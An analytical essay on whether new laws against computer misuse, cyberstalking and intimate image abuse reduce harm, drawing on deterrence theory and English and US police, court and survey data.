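# Do new technology crimes reduce harm? The evidence from intimate image, cyberstalking and computer misuse laws, and what it predicts for AI offences

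## The new offences and the ways a law can reduce harm

Legislatures have often responded to new technology by creating new crimes. Since the 1980s they have created offences for breaking into computers, stalking people electronically and spreading sexual images of people without their consent. They are now writing offences and heavier penalties for acts committed with artificial intelligence. Supporters expect such laws to protect victims. Researchers have studied whether they do, using police and court records, comparisons of places with and without a law, measurements taken around the time of police operations, experiments with offenders and studies of victims.

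The literature includes evidence on whether police and courts use an offence and evidence on whether fewer people become victims or victims suffer less. The two are easy to confuse, but prosecutors can bring thousands of charges without the number of victims falling, and a law that is almost never enforced can still change what people do. Telling them apart requires knowing what the laws prohibit and how prohibiting something could reduce harm.

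### Three families of offence

The oldest family is computer misuse, meaning unauthorised access to, or interference with, computers and data. The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which broadened a narrow provision Congress had enacted two years earlier. The Act makes it a federal crime to access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it, and also covers damaging computers, using them for fraud and trading in passwords. In Britain, Stephen Gold and Robert Schifreen broke into Prestel, British Telecom's early online service, and prosecutors charged them under a forgery statute. In 1988 the House of Lords held that the statute did not cover what they had done. Parliament filled the gap with the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which created three offences of unauthorised access, unauthorised access with intent to commit a further crime, and unauthorised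 modification of data. In 2006 it rewrote the third so that it clearly covered denial-of-service attacks, which knock a target offline by flooding it with traffic.

Hackers and their victims often live in different countries. The Council of Europe therefore drew up the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which opened for signature in November 2001. States that join must criminalise a common list of acts, give their police powers to preserve, search and seize data, and help with one another's investigations.

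Cyberstalking means repeated unwanted contact, threats or surveillance by electronic means that cause fear or serious distress. California passed the first American stalking law in 1990. The other states followed within a few years, and many later added electronic communication to their laws. Congress created a federal offence in 1996, section 2261A of title 18, which at first covered only people who crossed a state line to stalk someone. Amendments in 2000 and 2006 extended it to conduct by mail and computer, and to conduct that causes substantial emotional distress. Previously, prosecutors had to show fear of death or serious injury. Prosecutors must still prove a "course of conduct", which means at least two acts.

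Existing laws could fail to cover the sharing of intimate images without consent. The law professors Citron and Franks (2014), in *Criminalizing Revenge Porn*, describe a woman they call Jane, whose former boyfriend uploaded a naked photograph of her to a website with her contact details. Strangers began to call and write, many of them wanting sex. Police officers told her they could do nothing. Her state's harassment law required a course of conduct, and the upload was a single event. He had not threatened her, and the laws against secret photography did not apply because she had agreed to the picture. A lawsuit was also unlikely to help much, because suing takes time and money, many perpetrators have no assets worth pursuing, and winning cannot undo the spread of an image.

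The third family of offences, intimate image abuse, was created largely to close that gap. It covers taking, making, sharing or threatening to share sexual images of a person without consent. New Jersey legislated in 2004, but most American laws date from 2013 or later. Sales and Magaldi (2020), in *Deconstructing the Statutory Landscape of “Revenge Porn”*, counted forty-six states, the District of Columbia and Guam that had enacted criminal statutes since 2013. South Carolina, the last state without one, followed in 2025.

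The statutes differ a good deal in what prosecutors must prove, and Sales and Magaldi, who analysed them element by element, argue that each additional element lets more offenders escape. Intent to harm is an important example. They cite a 2017 survey by the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, an American campaign group, in which 79 per cent of people who had shared intimate images without consent said they were "just sharing images with friends" and only 12 per cent gave revenge as a motive. If those answers are roughly honest, a statute that requires intent to distress or harass the victim leaves out most of the conduct. England's 2015 offence, in section 33 of the Criminal Justice and Courts Act, also required an intent to cause distress. Parliament added threats to share in 2021, then replaced the whole provision through the Online Safety Act 2023. Since January 2024 the basic offence has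 required only that a person shared an intimate image without consent and without a reasonable belief in consent.

The families of offence overlap. Hunter Moore ran IsAnyoneUp.com, which published images that other people sent in. He also paid a hacker to steal more from victims' email accounts, and he pleaded guilty to federal charges that included computer misuse. Kevin Bollaert, who ran a similar site and made victims pay to have pictures removed, faced charges of extortion and identity theft, and a Californian jury convicted him. Older law therefore already reached some of the worst commercial operators. Prosecutors may sometimes use a new offence where an old one would have worked, so the new offence adds only what existing law did not already allow.

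### Routes other than fear

Prison prevents offending by confining the offender, which criminologists call incapacitation. For this to reduce harm much, a few people must be doing much of the damage, courts must send them to prison, and nobody must take their place. Each added year of a sentence tends to prevent less crime, because more of the people confined would have stopped offending anyway. Daniel Nagin, in *Deterrence* (2017), cites American figures showing that released prisoners aged forty or over had a three-year rearrest rate for violent crime 56 per cent lower than those aged twenty-four or younger. He and his colleagues also found that prison leaves reoffending unchanged or slightly raises it compared with punishments outside prison. For image offences, imprisoning the offender leaves the copies in circulation.

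Creating an offence also lets police use investigative powers. In most legal systems they need a suspected crime before they can get a warrant, demand account records from a company or seize a server, and many states will help a foreign force only if the conduct is a crime in both countries. This is why the Budapest Convention sets out powers as well as crimes. A new offence can therefore help reduce harm even if it yields few convictions, because it may permit a takedown, in which the authorities seize or close a website or service. This works only if investigators know how to use the powers and do so before companies delete their logs.

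Removal means that the platform hosting a particular image deletes it. This may matter more to a victim than anything that happens to the offender. A conviction does not by itself get the image removed. Somebody has to find the copies, and the host needs a reason to delete them, usually a legal duty with a deadline.

A law can also reduce harm by recognising the victim. Police officers sent Jane away because no law described what had happened to her. Once a law does, a victim can make a report, and may gain access to protective orders, support services and compensation. This can reduce the harm that follows the act even if the law doesn't prevent it, but it depends on officers knowing the offence exists. In 2014 California's attorney general, Kamala Harris, set up a task force with victim advocates, police representatives and fifty technology companies, which produced an online hub of resources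 for investigators. In *When Law Frees Us to Speak*, Citron and Penney (2019) treat this kind of education as an important step in getting police to act.

### Deterrence and the expected sanction

Legislators most often have deterrence in mind: people refrain from an offence because they fear punishment. The standard way of writing this down comes from economics. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treats the offender as a person who compares what a crime would bring with what the same time and effort would bring elsewhere. The cost side, in its simplest form, is:

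*expected sanction = probability of punishment × severity of punishment*

A one in a hundred chance of two years in prison gives an expected sanction of about a week. Doubling either the sentence or the chance makes it two weeks. A legislature can double a maximum sentence with one vote, but doubling the chance of punishment takes more investigators, forensic laboratories, prosecutors and court time. Becker concluded that if offenders responded only to the expected sanction, the cheapest policy would be to catch very few offenders and punish them very heavily.

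He also knew that people with judicial experience thought certainty counted for more, and he worked out what would have to be true for them to be right. Let *Y* be the offender's gain from the crime, *f* the punishment in money terms, *p* the probability of punishment and *U* the satisfaction, or utility, that an outcome brings. The expected utility of the crime is then:

*p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y)*

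A one per cent rise in *p* lowers this sum in proportion to the whole loss from the punishment, *U(Y) − U(Y − f)*. A one per cent rise in *f* lowers it in proportion to *f* times the loss from the last unit of punishment. Certainty therefore matters more than severity when the last unit hurts less than the average one, for example if a fifth year in prison adds less misery than the first. Economists call such preferences risk-seeking. Becker inferred that offenders must, on balance, have them, but *Forfeiture of Illegal Gains, Attempts, and Implied Risk Preferences* shows that this inference fails once the model allows for failed attempts and for the possibility that offenders forfeit what they took. A thief who loses the loot on arrest has a reason to fear arrest apart from the sentence.

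The field evidence supports the same ranking whatever the explanation. Nagin singles out five studies of the threat of prison as convincing. California's "three strikes" law threatened people who had two qualifying convictions with twenty-five years or more for a third. Their arrest rate was about 20 per cent lower than that of a comparable group with only one, though the cost of the extra imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit. In Richmond, Virginia, the threat of much longer federal sentences for gun crimes had no apparent deterrent effect. Two studies followed young people past the age at which adult courts take over and penalties jump. Neither found a convincing fall in offending, although in one of them young men came to think jail for car theft more likely, by 5.2 percentage points on average. The fifth study, an experiment on unpaid fines, found that the imminent threat of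 jail, even for a short time, was a powerful incentive to pay. Nagin concludes that short sentences can deter, but that adding years to an already long sentence has little or no further effect.

The results for police presence are much more consistent. In a randomised experiment in Minneapolis, doubling patrols at high-crime places cut calls to the police by 6 to 13 per cent. When terror alerts put more officers around the Mall in Washington, crime there fell. Durlauf and Nagin (2009), in *The Deterrent Effect of Imprisonment*, argue on this basis for moving money from long sentences to policing, though they call their conclusions tentative.

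Nagin divides the probability of punishment into steps: police must catch the offender, prosecutors must charge, a court must convict and a judge must impose a real penalty. If one victim in ten reports, police identify the offender in half of those cases, a fifth of those identified are charged and courts convict four in five, the probability of conviction is 0.8 per cent. It is this low mainly because of attrition, the loss of cases at each step, which a longer maximum sentence does not reduce. Nagin argues that the evidence that certainty of punishment deters is almost entirely about the first step, the chance that police catch the offender. Arrest alone can lose a person their job, their reputation and their family's goodwill, whatever a court does later.

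However, whether certainty of punishment deters more than severity is not settled for online offences. Nagin distinguishes police who deter by their presence, whom he calls sentinels, from police who arrest after the event, and he finds strong evidence of deterrence only for sentinels. In one of his examples, German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in 1944, and street crimes such as robbery rose sharply, while fraud, which patrols do little to prevent, changed less. A police patrol would not encounter someone uploading an image from home. The nearest online equivalents to sentinels would be platform checks at the moment of upload, or police messages that reach would-be attackers while they are still looking for a tool.

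Speed of punishment is the third classical element of deterrence, and reviewers disagree about it. Tyler (2024) ranks it second, behind likelihood and ahead of severity. Nagin notes that researchers have studied it far less, partly because it is hard to measure, and that even the theory is ambiguous, since a rational person might prefer to get a prison term over with.

All of this assumes that people know about the penalty. A US Office of Justice Programs summary of Nagin's work gives offenders' ignorance of the sanctions for particular crimes as one reason why harsher penalties fail to deter. Janice Nadler's *Expressive law and social norms* (2024) argues that most people do not know most criminal rules and assume that the law matches their own moral intuitions. Someone who thinks it harmless to share an intimate picture of a former girlfriend will therefore tend to assume that it is legal,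 even after a new offence prohibits it.

### What people learn from a law

An expressive effect is a change in behaviour caused by what people take a law to mean about right and wrong, apart from its penalties. Sunstein's *On the Expressive Function of Law* (1996) argues that the idea makes most sense for laws that aim to change social norms. The University of Chicago Law School's *Why Do People Obey the Law?* reports two mechanisms proposed by Richard McAdams, a law professor there. The first is coordination. For example, a driver obeys a one-way sign because other drivers expect it and a collision is likely otherwise, not because of a possible fine. The second is information. A new smoking ban may reveal that disapproval of smoking has grown, or that lawmakers now believe smoke is more dangerous than people had thought, and both smokers and non-smokers adjust their behaviour.

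Danielle Citron, in *Law's Expressive Value in Combating Cyber Gender Harassment* (2009), applied this to online abuse. She argued that a law could condemn the conduct, get women's complaints heard and shift the norms of acceptable behaviour online. Citron and Penney later added an effect on victims, who may take a law as a sign that the public values their presence and so stay online when they would otherwise have withdrawn. To test this, they surveyed more than 1,200 American internet users about a hypothetical tough new cyberharassment law, and reported that it made women more willing to express themselves. The survey measured only what respondents said they would do.

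Supporters of the theory usually point to smoking, drunk driving and dog fouling. Dog fouling is the strongest example, because towns rarely enforce their rules on it, yet owners largely comply. The rules work by giving neighbours the confidence to object. The law's effect on smoking is harder to judge. Citron and Penney credit the law with reducing smoking, but Nadler describes a long process in which medical evidence, public concern and regulation reinforced one another, so it is hard to say how much the law achieved.

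McAdams concedes that his coordination theory does not apply to people who are happy to quarrel, and that the law needs sanctions or legitimacy to influence them. In intimate image abuse, a person who forwards a picture to friends without thinking may well stop on learning that others regard it as a crime, but a former partner who posts it to humiliate someone already knows that people disapprove and may be counting on a scandal. Nadler adds that law has little power over beliefs that people tie to their group identity or hold as strong moral convictions. She also finds that when people feel legal incentives forced them to change, their underlying attitudes tend to stay the same, so deterrence can work against a law's expressive effect. That effect depends on publicity, some legitimacy and an audience that has not made up its mind.

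### Symbolic legislation

Critics use the term "symbolic legislation" for laws that signal disapproval but lack the means, or the enforcement, to change the conduct they name. The idea owes most to the American political scientist Murray Edelman, who argued in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964) that many regulatory statutes reassure an anxious public, which then stops watching, while well-organised interests keep the tangible benefits. The Norwegian sociologist Vilhelm Aubert found a case in his country's 1948 law on the working conditions of housemaids. Its penalty clause was so hard to use that it had hardly any effect, which suited a parliament where reformers wanted a law and their opponents did not want it enforced. The American legal scholar John Dwyer later described environmental statutes with standards so absolute that the responsible agency could not apply them.

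New technology offences are open to the same suspicion because a legislature can create them without adding detectives, clearing forensic backlogs or expanding the courts.

Some scholars think a symbolic law can be worth having even if it never changes the number of offences. Nadler observes that people who fought over American sodomy laws mostly understood that the laws would not change anyone's sexual behaviour; they cared about what sort of community they lived in. Citron and Franks count the right degree of social condemnation among the reasons for making intimate image abuse a crime, and the Dutch legal theorist Bart van Klink has defended symbolic laws as a way of opening a public conversation about a value. Sunstein, who is sympathetic to expressive law, argues that lawmakers should not enact a legal statement that has bad consequences, however noble it sounds. False reassurance would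 be one such consequence, and lost respect for law might be another. In an experiment that Nadler describes, people who learned that an accomplice they thought guilty had gone unpunished were then more inclined to ignore a judge's instructions as mock jurors in an unrelated trial. This is a single laboratory result about one vivid injustice, and an offence that police quietly never use may not have the same effect.

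### Why recorded crime can rise while harm falls

Police statistics can mislead about whether an offence works, because they count only the incidents police record, and a new offence changes what police record. Police gain a category for acts that previously had none. Victims who hear of the law come forward, as Citron and Penney say victims of online abuse slowly did, and officers who once turned people away write reports. The invented figures below show how these changes affect recorded crime when the law is working.

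| | Year before the law | Year after the law |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| Share that victims report | 2% | 5% |
| Recorded crimes | 200 | 450 |
| Convictions | 20 | 30 |
| Convictions per recorded crime | 10% | 6.7% |
| Convictions per incident | 0.20% | 0.33% |

Harm has fallen by a tenth and an offender's real risk has risen by two thirds, yet recorded crime has more than doubled and the conviction rate a newspaper would report has dropped. Early research on deterrence had a similar problem. Durlauf and Nagin explain that studies from the 1960s and 1970s compared states' crime rates with their rates of imprisonment per recorded crime. Recorded crime is the numerator of the crime rate and the denominator of the imprisonment rate, so a counting error that raises one lowers the other, and the data show a deterrent effect that may not exist.

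The number of convictions is no better a measure. In Becker's notation, convictions equal *p* × *O*, the probability of conviction times the number of offences. Thirty convictions could mean a 0.3 per cent risk spread over 10,000 offences, or a 0.1 per cent risk spread over 30,000. Convictions can rise because enforcement has improved or because the abuse has spread, and a law that deterred everybody would produce none.

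Researchers want to know prevalence, the share of people who suffered an act in a given period. They usually estimate it by survey, and the result depends on how the question is worded. Sales and Magaldi cite two estimates of the share of people who had ever been victims. The first, from a 2016 American telephone survey of 3,002 internet users, was one American in twenty-five. The second, from a 2017 Australian study, was 23 per cent of people aged sixteen to forty-five. The definitions differ too much to support a comparison between the countries. Lifetime figures also hardly respond to a new law, because past victims are still counted. A survey meant to detect a law's effect has to ask about the past year and be repeated later.

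Even a good local measure can mislead if enforcement displaces offending to other places, targets, tools or services. Displacement has been a smaller problem on the street than many feared. Nagin reports a review of nine evaluations of concentrated patrols that found no material shift of crime to the surrounding blocks, and in some cases a fall there too. Moving is easier online, because a burglar who changes districts must learn new streets, while someone who loses a website needs only another address or a private group like "Marines United", the secret Facebook page on which thousands of serving and retired American marines and sailors shared images of female colleagues in 2016. A study that counts images only on the closed site will record a success even if the images have moved elsewhere.

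## Police and court records on intimate image abuse

Sharing a private sexual image to cause distress became a crime in England and Wales in 2015. This is a good case for studying what happens after Parliament passes a new offence, because police forces give every crime they record a numbered outcome, such as a charge, a caution or a finding that the evidence is too weak, and anyone can request the figures under freedom of information law. The figures are good evidence of how often police use the offence, but much poorer evidence of how much abuse occurs.

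### What became of 21,905 recorded offences

The domestic abuse charity Refuge led the campaign that made threats to share intimate images a crime in 2021. Early in 2026 it asked all 43 territorial police forces in England and Wales how many intimate image offences they had recorded since July 2021 and how those cases had ended. Twenty-seven forces answered in time, and 25 of them gave outcomes. *Intimate Image Abuse Research Reveals Rising Reports but Low Charge Rates*, by Refuge researcher Fflur Jones, reports that those 25 forces recorded 21,905 offences up to the end of February 2026. Police charged or summonsed a suspect in 1,047 of them, or 4.8 per cent.

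In most of the other cases (12,265, or 56 per cent of the total), police identified a suspect but nobody was charged. In 6,848 of these, the victim withdrew or did not support the case, for reasons that include fear of reprisal and loss of faith in the police. In the other 5,417, the victim was willing to continue, but problems with the evidence prevented a charge. The remaining 8,593 cases include those with no identified suspect, those that ended in a caution and those still open.

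About 92 per cent of cases with a known suspect ended without a charge. Of the 13,312 cases that ended either in a charge or in one of the two kinds of failure with a known suspect, only 1,047 ended in a charge. The Police Professional article *Closing the intimate image abuse gap* (2026) mistakenly gives the 56 per cent as this share.

A quarter of all cases fail because of problems with evidence even though the victim is cooperating, which is surprising because image offences usually leave a digital trail. Refuge's specialist technology team says this happens because victims often do not have the images themselves and police can be slow to take the suspect's devices. Officers have invited suspects to a voluntary interview, which gives the suspects time to delete files, and have sometimes taken the victim's phone rather than the suspect's. The team learns this from the women it supports,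 who may be the ones the police served worst, so it cannot say how often any of it happens.

The same statute applies throughout England and Wales, but the charge rate was 10.4 per cent in Cheshire (94 of 907), 8.4 per cent in Norfolk and 2.8 per cent in Durham. Dyfed-Powys, in Wales, charged one suspect in 112 cases. The wording of the law cannot explain differences that large. Some forces may investigate better, and others may record more doubtful reports, which lowers the rate without changing the number of people charged.

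The largest gap in the data is London, because the Metropolitan Police did not supply figures in time. Kent, Essex, Merseyside and Thames Valley didn't either. West Midlands Police, whose data Refuge left out as too limited, has published tables that add up to 3,084 offences from July 2022 to February 2026 and 66 charges, a charge rate of 2.1 per cent. Adding them to Refuge's total would lower the overall rate to about 4.5 per cent. Dorset Police, also missing from the study, had a higher rate, with five charges for 70 recorded offences against adults in the first year of the current law.

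In October 2026 the campaign group #NotYourPorn, the Centre for Women's Justice and the law firm Leigh Day submitted a super-complaint, a formal complaint about a pattern in policing rather than a single case. #NotYourPorn's *Super-complaint* reports a charge rate of 4.5 per cent across 39 forces in 2025. Refuge's rate, from fewer forces, was nearly the same, so the missing forces do not seem to have distorted it much.

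### The falling charge rate

The 25 police forces in Refuge's data recorded 4,058 offences and charged 236 suspects in the year to June 2022. In the year to June 2025 they recorded 5,151 offences and charged 233 suspects. Recorded offences rose by 26.9 per cent and the charge rate fell from 5.8 to 4.5 per cent, almost entirely because more offences were recorded. Charges in the West Midlands followed a similar pattern, with 20 in 2022/23, 16 the next year and 20 the year after. Perhaps investigators and forensic laboratories can handle only so many of these cases a year, however many are reported. The records are consistent with that, but they would look the same if the additional reports were weaker.

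Part of the fall may also be due to timing, because investigations take months and the newest cases have had the least time to finish. The Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026) reports that the charge rate for sexual offences recorded in the year to March 2025 was 4.2 per cent when first published and 7.4 per cent a year later, after more investigations had closed. Refuge's data stop eight months after the end of its 2024/25 year, while offences from 2021/22 had nearly four years to reach a charge.

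In the West Midlands Police tables, only 10 of the 904 offences from 2024/25 still awaited an outcome. Even if all 10 ended in a charge, the charge rate for that year would rise by only about one percentage point. Delay probably explains some of the fall in Refuge's figures, but not why the rate is so low.

Charge rates are also low for other offences. By the end of the year to March 2026, police had charged a suspect in 4.7 per cent of that year's sexual offences, 4.5 per cent of its stalking and harassment offences and 5.0 per cent of its residential burglaries. The charge rate across all crimes against individuals, businesses and other organisations rose from 4.6 per cent in the year to March 2022 to 7.3 per cent in the year to March 2026, but the rate for image offences fell over much of that period.

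The charge rate also excludes cautions and other out-of-court disposals. The West Midlands tables include 70 of these, slightly more than the 66 charges, and counting both brings the share of cases with some sanction to 4.4 per cent. Some charges are also for a different crime, because prosecutors may choose a lesser offence than the one police recorded. The Home Office found that they had done so in 6.7 per cent of charges for sexual offences.

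### Why recorded offences rose

Refuge welcomes the growth in recorded threats as a sign that the law it campaigned for is having an effect. The timing suggests that much of the increase in image offences as a whole simply reflects the introduction of new offences. Refuge's totals imply that recorded offences fell from about 4,500 in the year to June 2023 to about 4,100 in the year to June 2024, then rose by 25.8 per cent the following year. That was the first full year of the current offences, which the Online Safety Act 2023 created and which took effect on 31 January 2024.

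The Office for National Statistics (ONS) found a similar jump in national figures. Police in England and Wales recorded 209,079 sexual offences in the year to March 2025, 11 per cent more than the year before. About 13,000 of the 20,435 additional offences fell under two headings that the Act had added: sharing or threatening to share an intimate image, and cyberflashing, which means sending someone an unwanted picture of genitals. Without them, the rise would have been about 4 per cent. ONS reported a 4 per cent annual increase in recorded sexual offences in the year to June 2026, when the headings were no longer new.

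Some of those 13,000 acts would also have been crimes under the 2015 law. West Midlands police recorded 823 offences under the old provision in 2022/23 and 904 under the new ones in 2024/25. Counting only the new offences would show a rise from zero to 904, although the force's caseload grew by about a tenth.

Recorded threats to share intimate images rose by 344 per cent between 2021/22 and 2024/25 in the only eleven forces that could separate them from other image offences. But forces had no formal duty to record threats as such until the end of January 2024, and Jones accepts that part of the increase reflects better recording. In eight forces that could match threats to outcomes, police charged a suspect in 5.1 per cent of the threats recorded in the year to June 2025. In the West Midlands, police brought three charges for 258 threats that year. Refuge says its technology team has never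 supported a woman whose perpetrator was convicted of a threat. Police Professional reported this as "Not one conviction. In five years.", but the statement covers only Refuge's own clients.

Better recording does not account for all of the growth. In the eight months to February 2026, two years after the law changed, the police forces in Refuge's figures recorded 4,065 offences. That is about 6,100 a year, some 18 per cent more than the year before. More victims may have come forward, or there may have been more abuse, and police records can't show how much of the increase comes from each. The police expect the count to keep rising, which the NCVPP's *Violence Against Women & Girls and Public Protection Strategic Threat Risk Assessment* (2026), from the national police centre for these crimes, attributes to better recording and identification and to work on victims' confidence in reporting.

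The Act's basic offence no longer requires an intent to cause distress. If that requirement had been the main obstacle to enforcement, as Sales and Magaldi's argument would suggest, the basic offence should have produced many cases. In the West Midlands it accounts for 199 of the 1,967 offences that police recorded under the new provisions, about one in ten. Officers may record the more serious offence out of habit, or victims may seldom learn that friends have shared their pictures without malice, and so cannot report it. Police charged a suspect in 8 of the 199 cases (4 per cent), compared with 2.1 per cent for sharing with intent to distress or for sexual gratification. A higher charge rate for the basic offence is what one would expect if intent is hard to prove, but eight charges are too few to rely on.

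### From the act to the conviction

The charge rate covers only one of the steps at which cases drop out. The whole chain, in its simplest form, is:

*share of acts punished = share reported × share of reports charged × share of charges that end in conviction*

This estimate assumes that victims report 20 per cent of acts. Refuge puts the charge rate at 4.8 per cent. *Number of rape suspects charged reaches 20-year high, new data reveals*, from the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which brings most prosecutions in England and Wales, gives a conviction rate of four in five for all crime. At these rates, about 0.8 per cent of acts would lead to a conviction (0.20 × 0.048 × 0.80). Out of 10,000 acts, victims would report 2,000, police would charge a suspect in 96 and courts would convict in 77.

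The conviction rate for all crime may not apply to intimate image offences, but the rate for cyberflashing, a related offence, is close to it. Mancunian Matters' *Fewer than 50 convictions for cyberflashing in a year* reports 57 prosecutions and 43 convictions in 2024, a rate of about 75 per cent. Using this rate instead hardly changes the result.

The reporting rate matters much more. The nearest official figure is from the national crime survey, where ONS found that 6.3 per cent of people who had experienced indecent exposure or unwanted touching in the past year had told the police. For rape and assault by penetration, the End Violence Against Women Coalition (2025), a campaign group, cites an official figure of 14.7 per cent. #NotYourPorn surveyed victims of image abuse and found that 44 per cent had not gone to the police, so 56 per cent had. People who answer a campaign's survey about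 police failings are more likely than most victims to have dealt with the police, so 56 per cent is probably far too high for victims in general.

| Figures used | Reported | Charged | Convicted | Acts punished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% (assumed) | 4.8% | 80% | 0.77% |
| Conviction rate for cyberflashing | 20% (assumed) | 4.8% | 75% | 0.72% |
| Reporting rate for exposure and touching | 6.3% | 4.8% | 80% | 0.24% |
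| Reporting rate for rape | 14.7% | 4.8% | 80% | 0.56% |
| Reporting rate in the campaign survey | 56% | 4.8% | 80% | 2.2% |
| Every force charges as often as Cheshire | 20% (assumed) | 10.4% | 80% | 1.7% |
| Every charge ends in conviction | 20% (assumed) | 4.8% | 100% | 0.96% |

Doubling the reporting, charging or conviction rate would double the share of acts punished. The conviction rate has little room to improve, since convicting every defendant would raise that share only from 0.77 to 0.96 per cent. The charging rate has the most room. If every force matched Cheshire's, the share would more than double even if no more victims came forward. The share itself is uncertain mainly because the available figures for reporting differ ninefold.

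At the charging stage, weak evidence prevents more charges than victim withdrawal does, although more cases end through withdrawal. If police had kept half of the 6,848 victims who withdrew, the overall charge rate would have been about 7.3 per cent. This assumes that those cases would have met the same problems with evidence as the rest, since police charge a suspect in only about 16 per cent of cases with both a suspect and a willing victim. If better investigation had instead turned half of the 5,417 evidential failures into charges, the rate would have been about 17 per cent. Both figures are hypothetical, and some suspects in the evidential failures will have been innocent or impossible to trace.

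These rates are per act, so a persistent offender runs a higher risk of punishment. On the starting figures, someone who commits five such acts would have a nearly 4 per cent chance of being punished at least once, if each act carried the same independent chance.

Arrests are also more common than charges. In the first year of the new law, Northamptonshire Police recorded 99 reported cases with adult victims and made 25 arrests. If fear of arrest is the main deterrent, as Nagin argues, the relevant rate is closer to a quarter of reports than to a twentieth. A quarter of reports is about 5 per cent of acts at the assumed reporting rate. These figures cover one force and one year, and some cases may have involved more than one arrest.

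### What happens in court

Intimate image cases are hard to follow past the charge. Police count offences, prosecutors count cases or defendants, and the Ministry of Justice counts offenders. When someone asked the ONS for charges and convictions under the new offences, it referred them to the CPS. But the CPS does not centrally collate convictions and prison sentences for these offences, and its staff had to go through individual files to answer a question about a single police area. The ministry does publish sentences by offence code, according to a minister's answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Intimate Image Abuse* (2024).

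That area was West Yorkshire. The CPS's *'Revenge porn' prosecutions and outcomes for West Yorkshire police 2021 to 2024* lists 47 convictions from January 2021 to June 2024, 36 of which led to a custodial sentence. The CPS had destroyed another 27 files under its retention policy. Even if all 27 cases ended in conviction without custody, almost half of the convictions would have led to a custodial sentence. Some defendants may have faced more serious charges at the same time, so the image offence may not explain their sentences.

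There are far fewer convictions than recorded offences. West Yorkshire recorded 2,604 image offences in the period Refuge covered, roughly 560 a year, while the surviving files show 15 convictions in 2023. Punishment there looks rare but not especially light, and deterrence research gives least reason to expect much effect from that combination.

Courts can also make a deprivation order, which takes away property used in the crime, such as a phone or laptop. For image offences this may do more than prison to limit the harm, because it removes at least one copy from the person most likely to spread it. Ministers' figures in Parallel Parliament's *Intimate Image Abuse* (2025) show that courts made 41 such orders from 2017 to September 2024, with between one and eight a year through 2023 and 17 in the first nine months of 2024. Refuge describes cases in which police returned a suspect's device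 without wiping it and only advised him not to share the images again.

### Records elsewhere in the British Isles

The Police Service of Northern Ireland recorded 91 offences of sharing intimate images in the year to March 2025, with monthly counts between 2 and 15 (PSNI, 2025). With numbers that small, one investigation or publicity campaign could change the annual total by a large proportion. Scotland has a separate offence and count, and Police Scotland released its 2024 total in reply to an information request (*Crime stats*, 2025).

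Ireland's Coco's Law covers sharing or threatening to share intimate images. The Kildare Nationalist's *Number of 'Coco's Law' prosecutions last year rises by over 40%* reports growth, while the number of charges in England and Wales is flat. The Act also covers threatening and grossly offensive messages, so the increase may not have come from image cases. One defendant in the article had just turned 18 when, according to the prosecution, he posted intimate images of a 15-year-old girl in November 2022. He was 20 by the time his case was on its way to the circuit court for trial. If that delay is typical, punishment under the Irish law isn't swift either.

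### Why the records cannot measure harm

Police and prosecutors use the English offence, bringing several hundred charges a year. #NotYourPorn cites Home Office data showing 569 charges in 2025/26, and compares this with almost 25,000 reports to the Revenge Porn Helpline, a British support service, in 2025. These figures do not give a charge rate, because people can contact the helpline more than once or without telling the police.

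The growth in the helpline's caseload is hard to interpret for similar reasons. The National Police Chiefs' Council's *New online reporting service for victims of intimate image abuse* gives 521 cases in 2015 and 22,264 in 2024. This fortyfold rise in the decade after Parliament created the offence is no evidence that the offence reduced abuse. However, the helpline was far less well known in 2015, and nobody knows how many cases there would have been without the law.

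Police records also count incidents, not images or the people who saw them. Women were the victims in about 76 per cent of the offences in Refuge's study where police knew the victim's sex, but #NotYourPorn says that women and girls make up 98.9 per cent of reported images. A force could reduce the number of incidents while the most widely shared material, nearly all of it showing women, kept spreading.

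The central figures also do not separate AI-made images from photographs. In December 2025 a member of parliament asked how many sexual deepfakes police had recorded, and a Home Office minister replied in January 2026 that the government does not hold that information centrally (Parallel Parliament, *Intimate Image Abuse*, 2026). If AI tools have increased the abuse since 2023, the extra cases are in the national totals but cannot be identified there.

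The most basic difficulty is that police had no category for intimate image abuse until it became an offence in 2015, or for cyberflashing until 2024, so there are no earlier figures to compare with the later ones. A survey could supply them, because people can report what happened to them whether or not it was a crime at the time. But in the year to March 2025, the sexual assault questions in the Crime Survey for England and Wales covered rape, assault by penetration, indecent exposure and unwanted touching, but not the sharing of images.

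## Police and court records on cyberstalking, computer misuse and online platforms

The United States has a national survey that measures stalking itself, while England and Wales have no equivalent for image abuse. The Bureau of Justice Statistics, the Justice Department's statistical office, asks people aged sixteen or over what happened to them in the previous twelve months, whether or not they told the police. Its results for 2019, which the Office on Violence Against Women (2022) sent to Congress, allow us to compare the number of victims with the number who went to the police. For computer misuse and websites that promote prostitution, the most useful American records are counts of prosecutions.

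### How many stalking victims tell the police

The Bureau counts people as stalking victims if they experienced repeated unwanted contact or behaviour that frightened or seriously distressed them, or that would have made a reasonable person fear for their safety. By that definition, about 3.4 million Americans were victims in 2019, or 1.3 per cent of people aged sixteen or over.

The number of cyberstalking victims depends heavily on the definition. Stalkers used some form of technology, including phone calls and text messages, against about 2.7 million people. The Bureau's narrower estimate of 936,310 cyberstalking victims excludes calls, voice messages and texts because the survey asks about all three in one question. This estimate is probably too low, since about 1.5 million victims received unwanted emails or online messages. The Bureau seems to have dropped people whose stalkers also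 phoned or texted them.

People stalked only through technology are less likely than other stalking victims to go to the police, though the gap narrowed between the 2016 and 2019 surveys.

| How the stalker acted | Victims, 2016 | Told police | Victims, 2019 | Told police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional means only, such as following | 703,000 | 38.9% | 681,000 | 29.6% |
| Technology only | 1,316,000 | 15.9% | 1,119,000 | 22.7% |
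| Both | 1,769,000 | 32.9% | 1,620,000 | 32.3% |
| All victims | 3,789,000 | 28.1% | 3,420,000 | 28.7% |

An estimated 209,000 people told the police about technology-only stalking in 2016 and 254,000 in 2019, based on the number of victims multiplied by the share who reported. Reports rose by about 21 per cent while the number of victims fell by 15 per cent, so a police chief who saw only the reports would have wrongly thought that online stalking was getting worse. The fall in victims is not evidence that any law worked, because every state had had a stalking law for two decades by then and the survey was not designed to find out why stalking fell.

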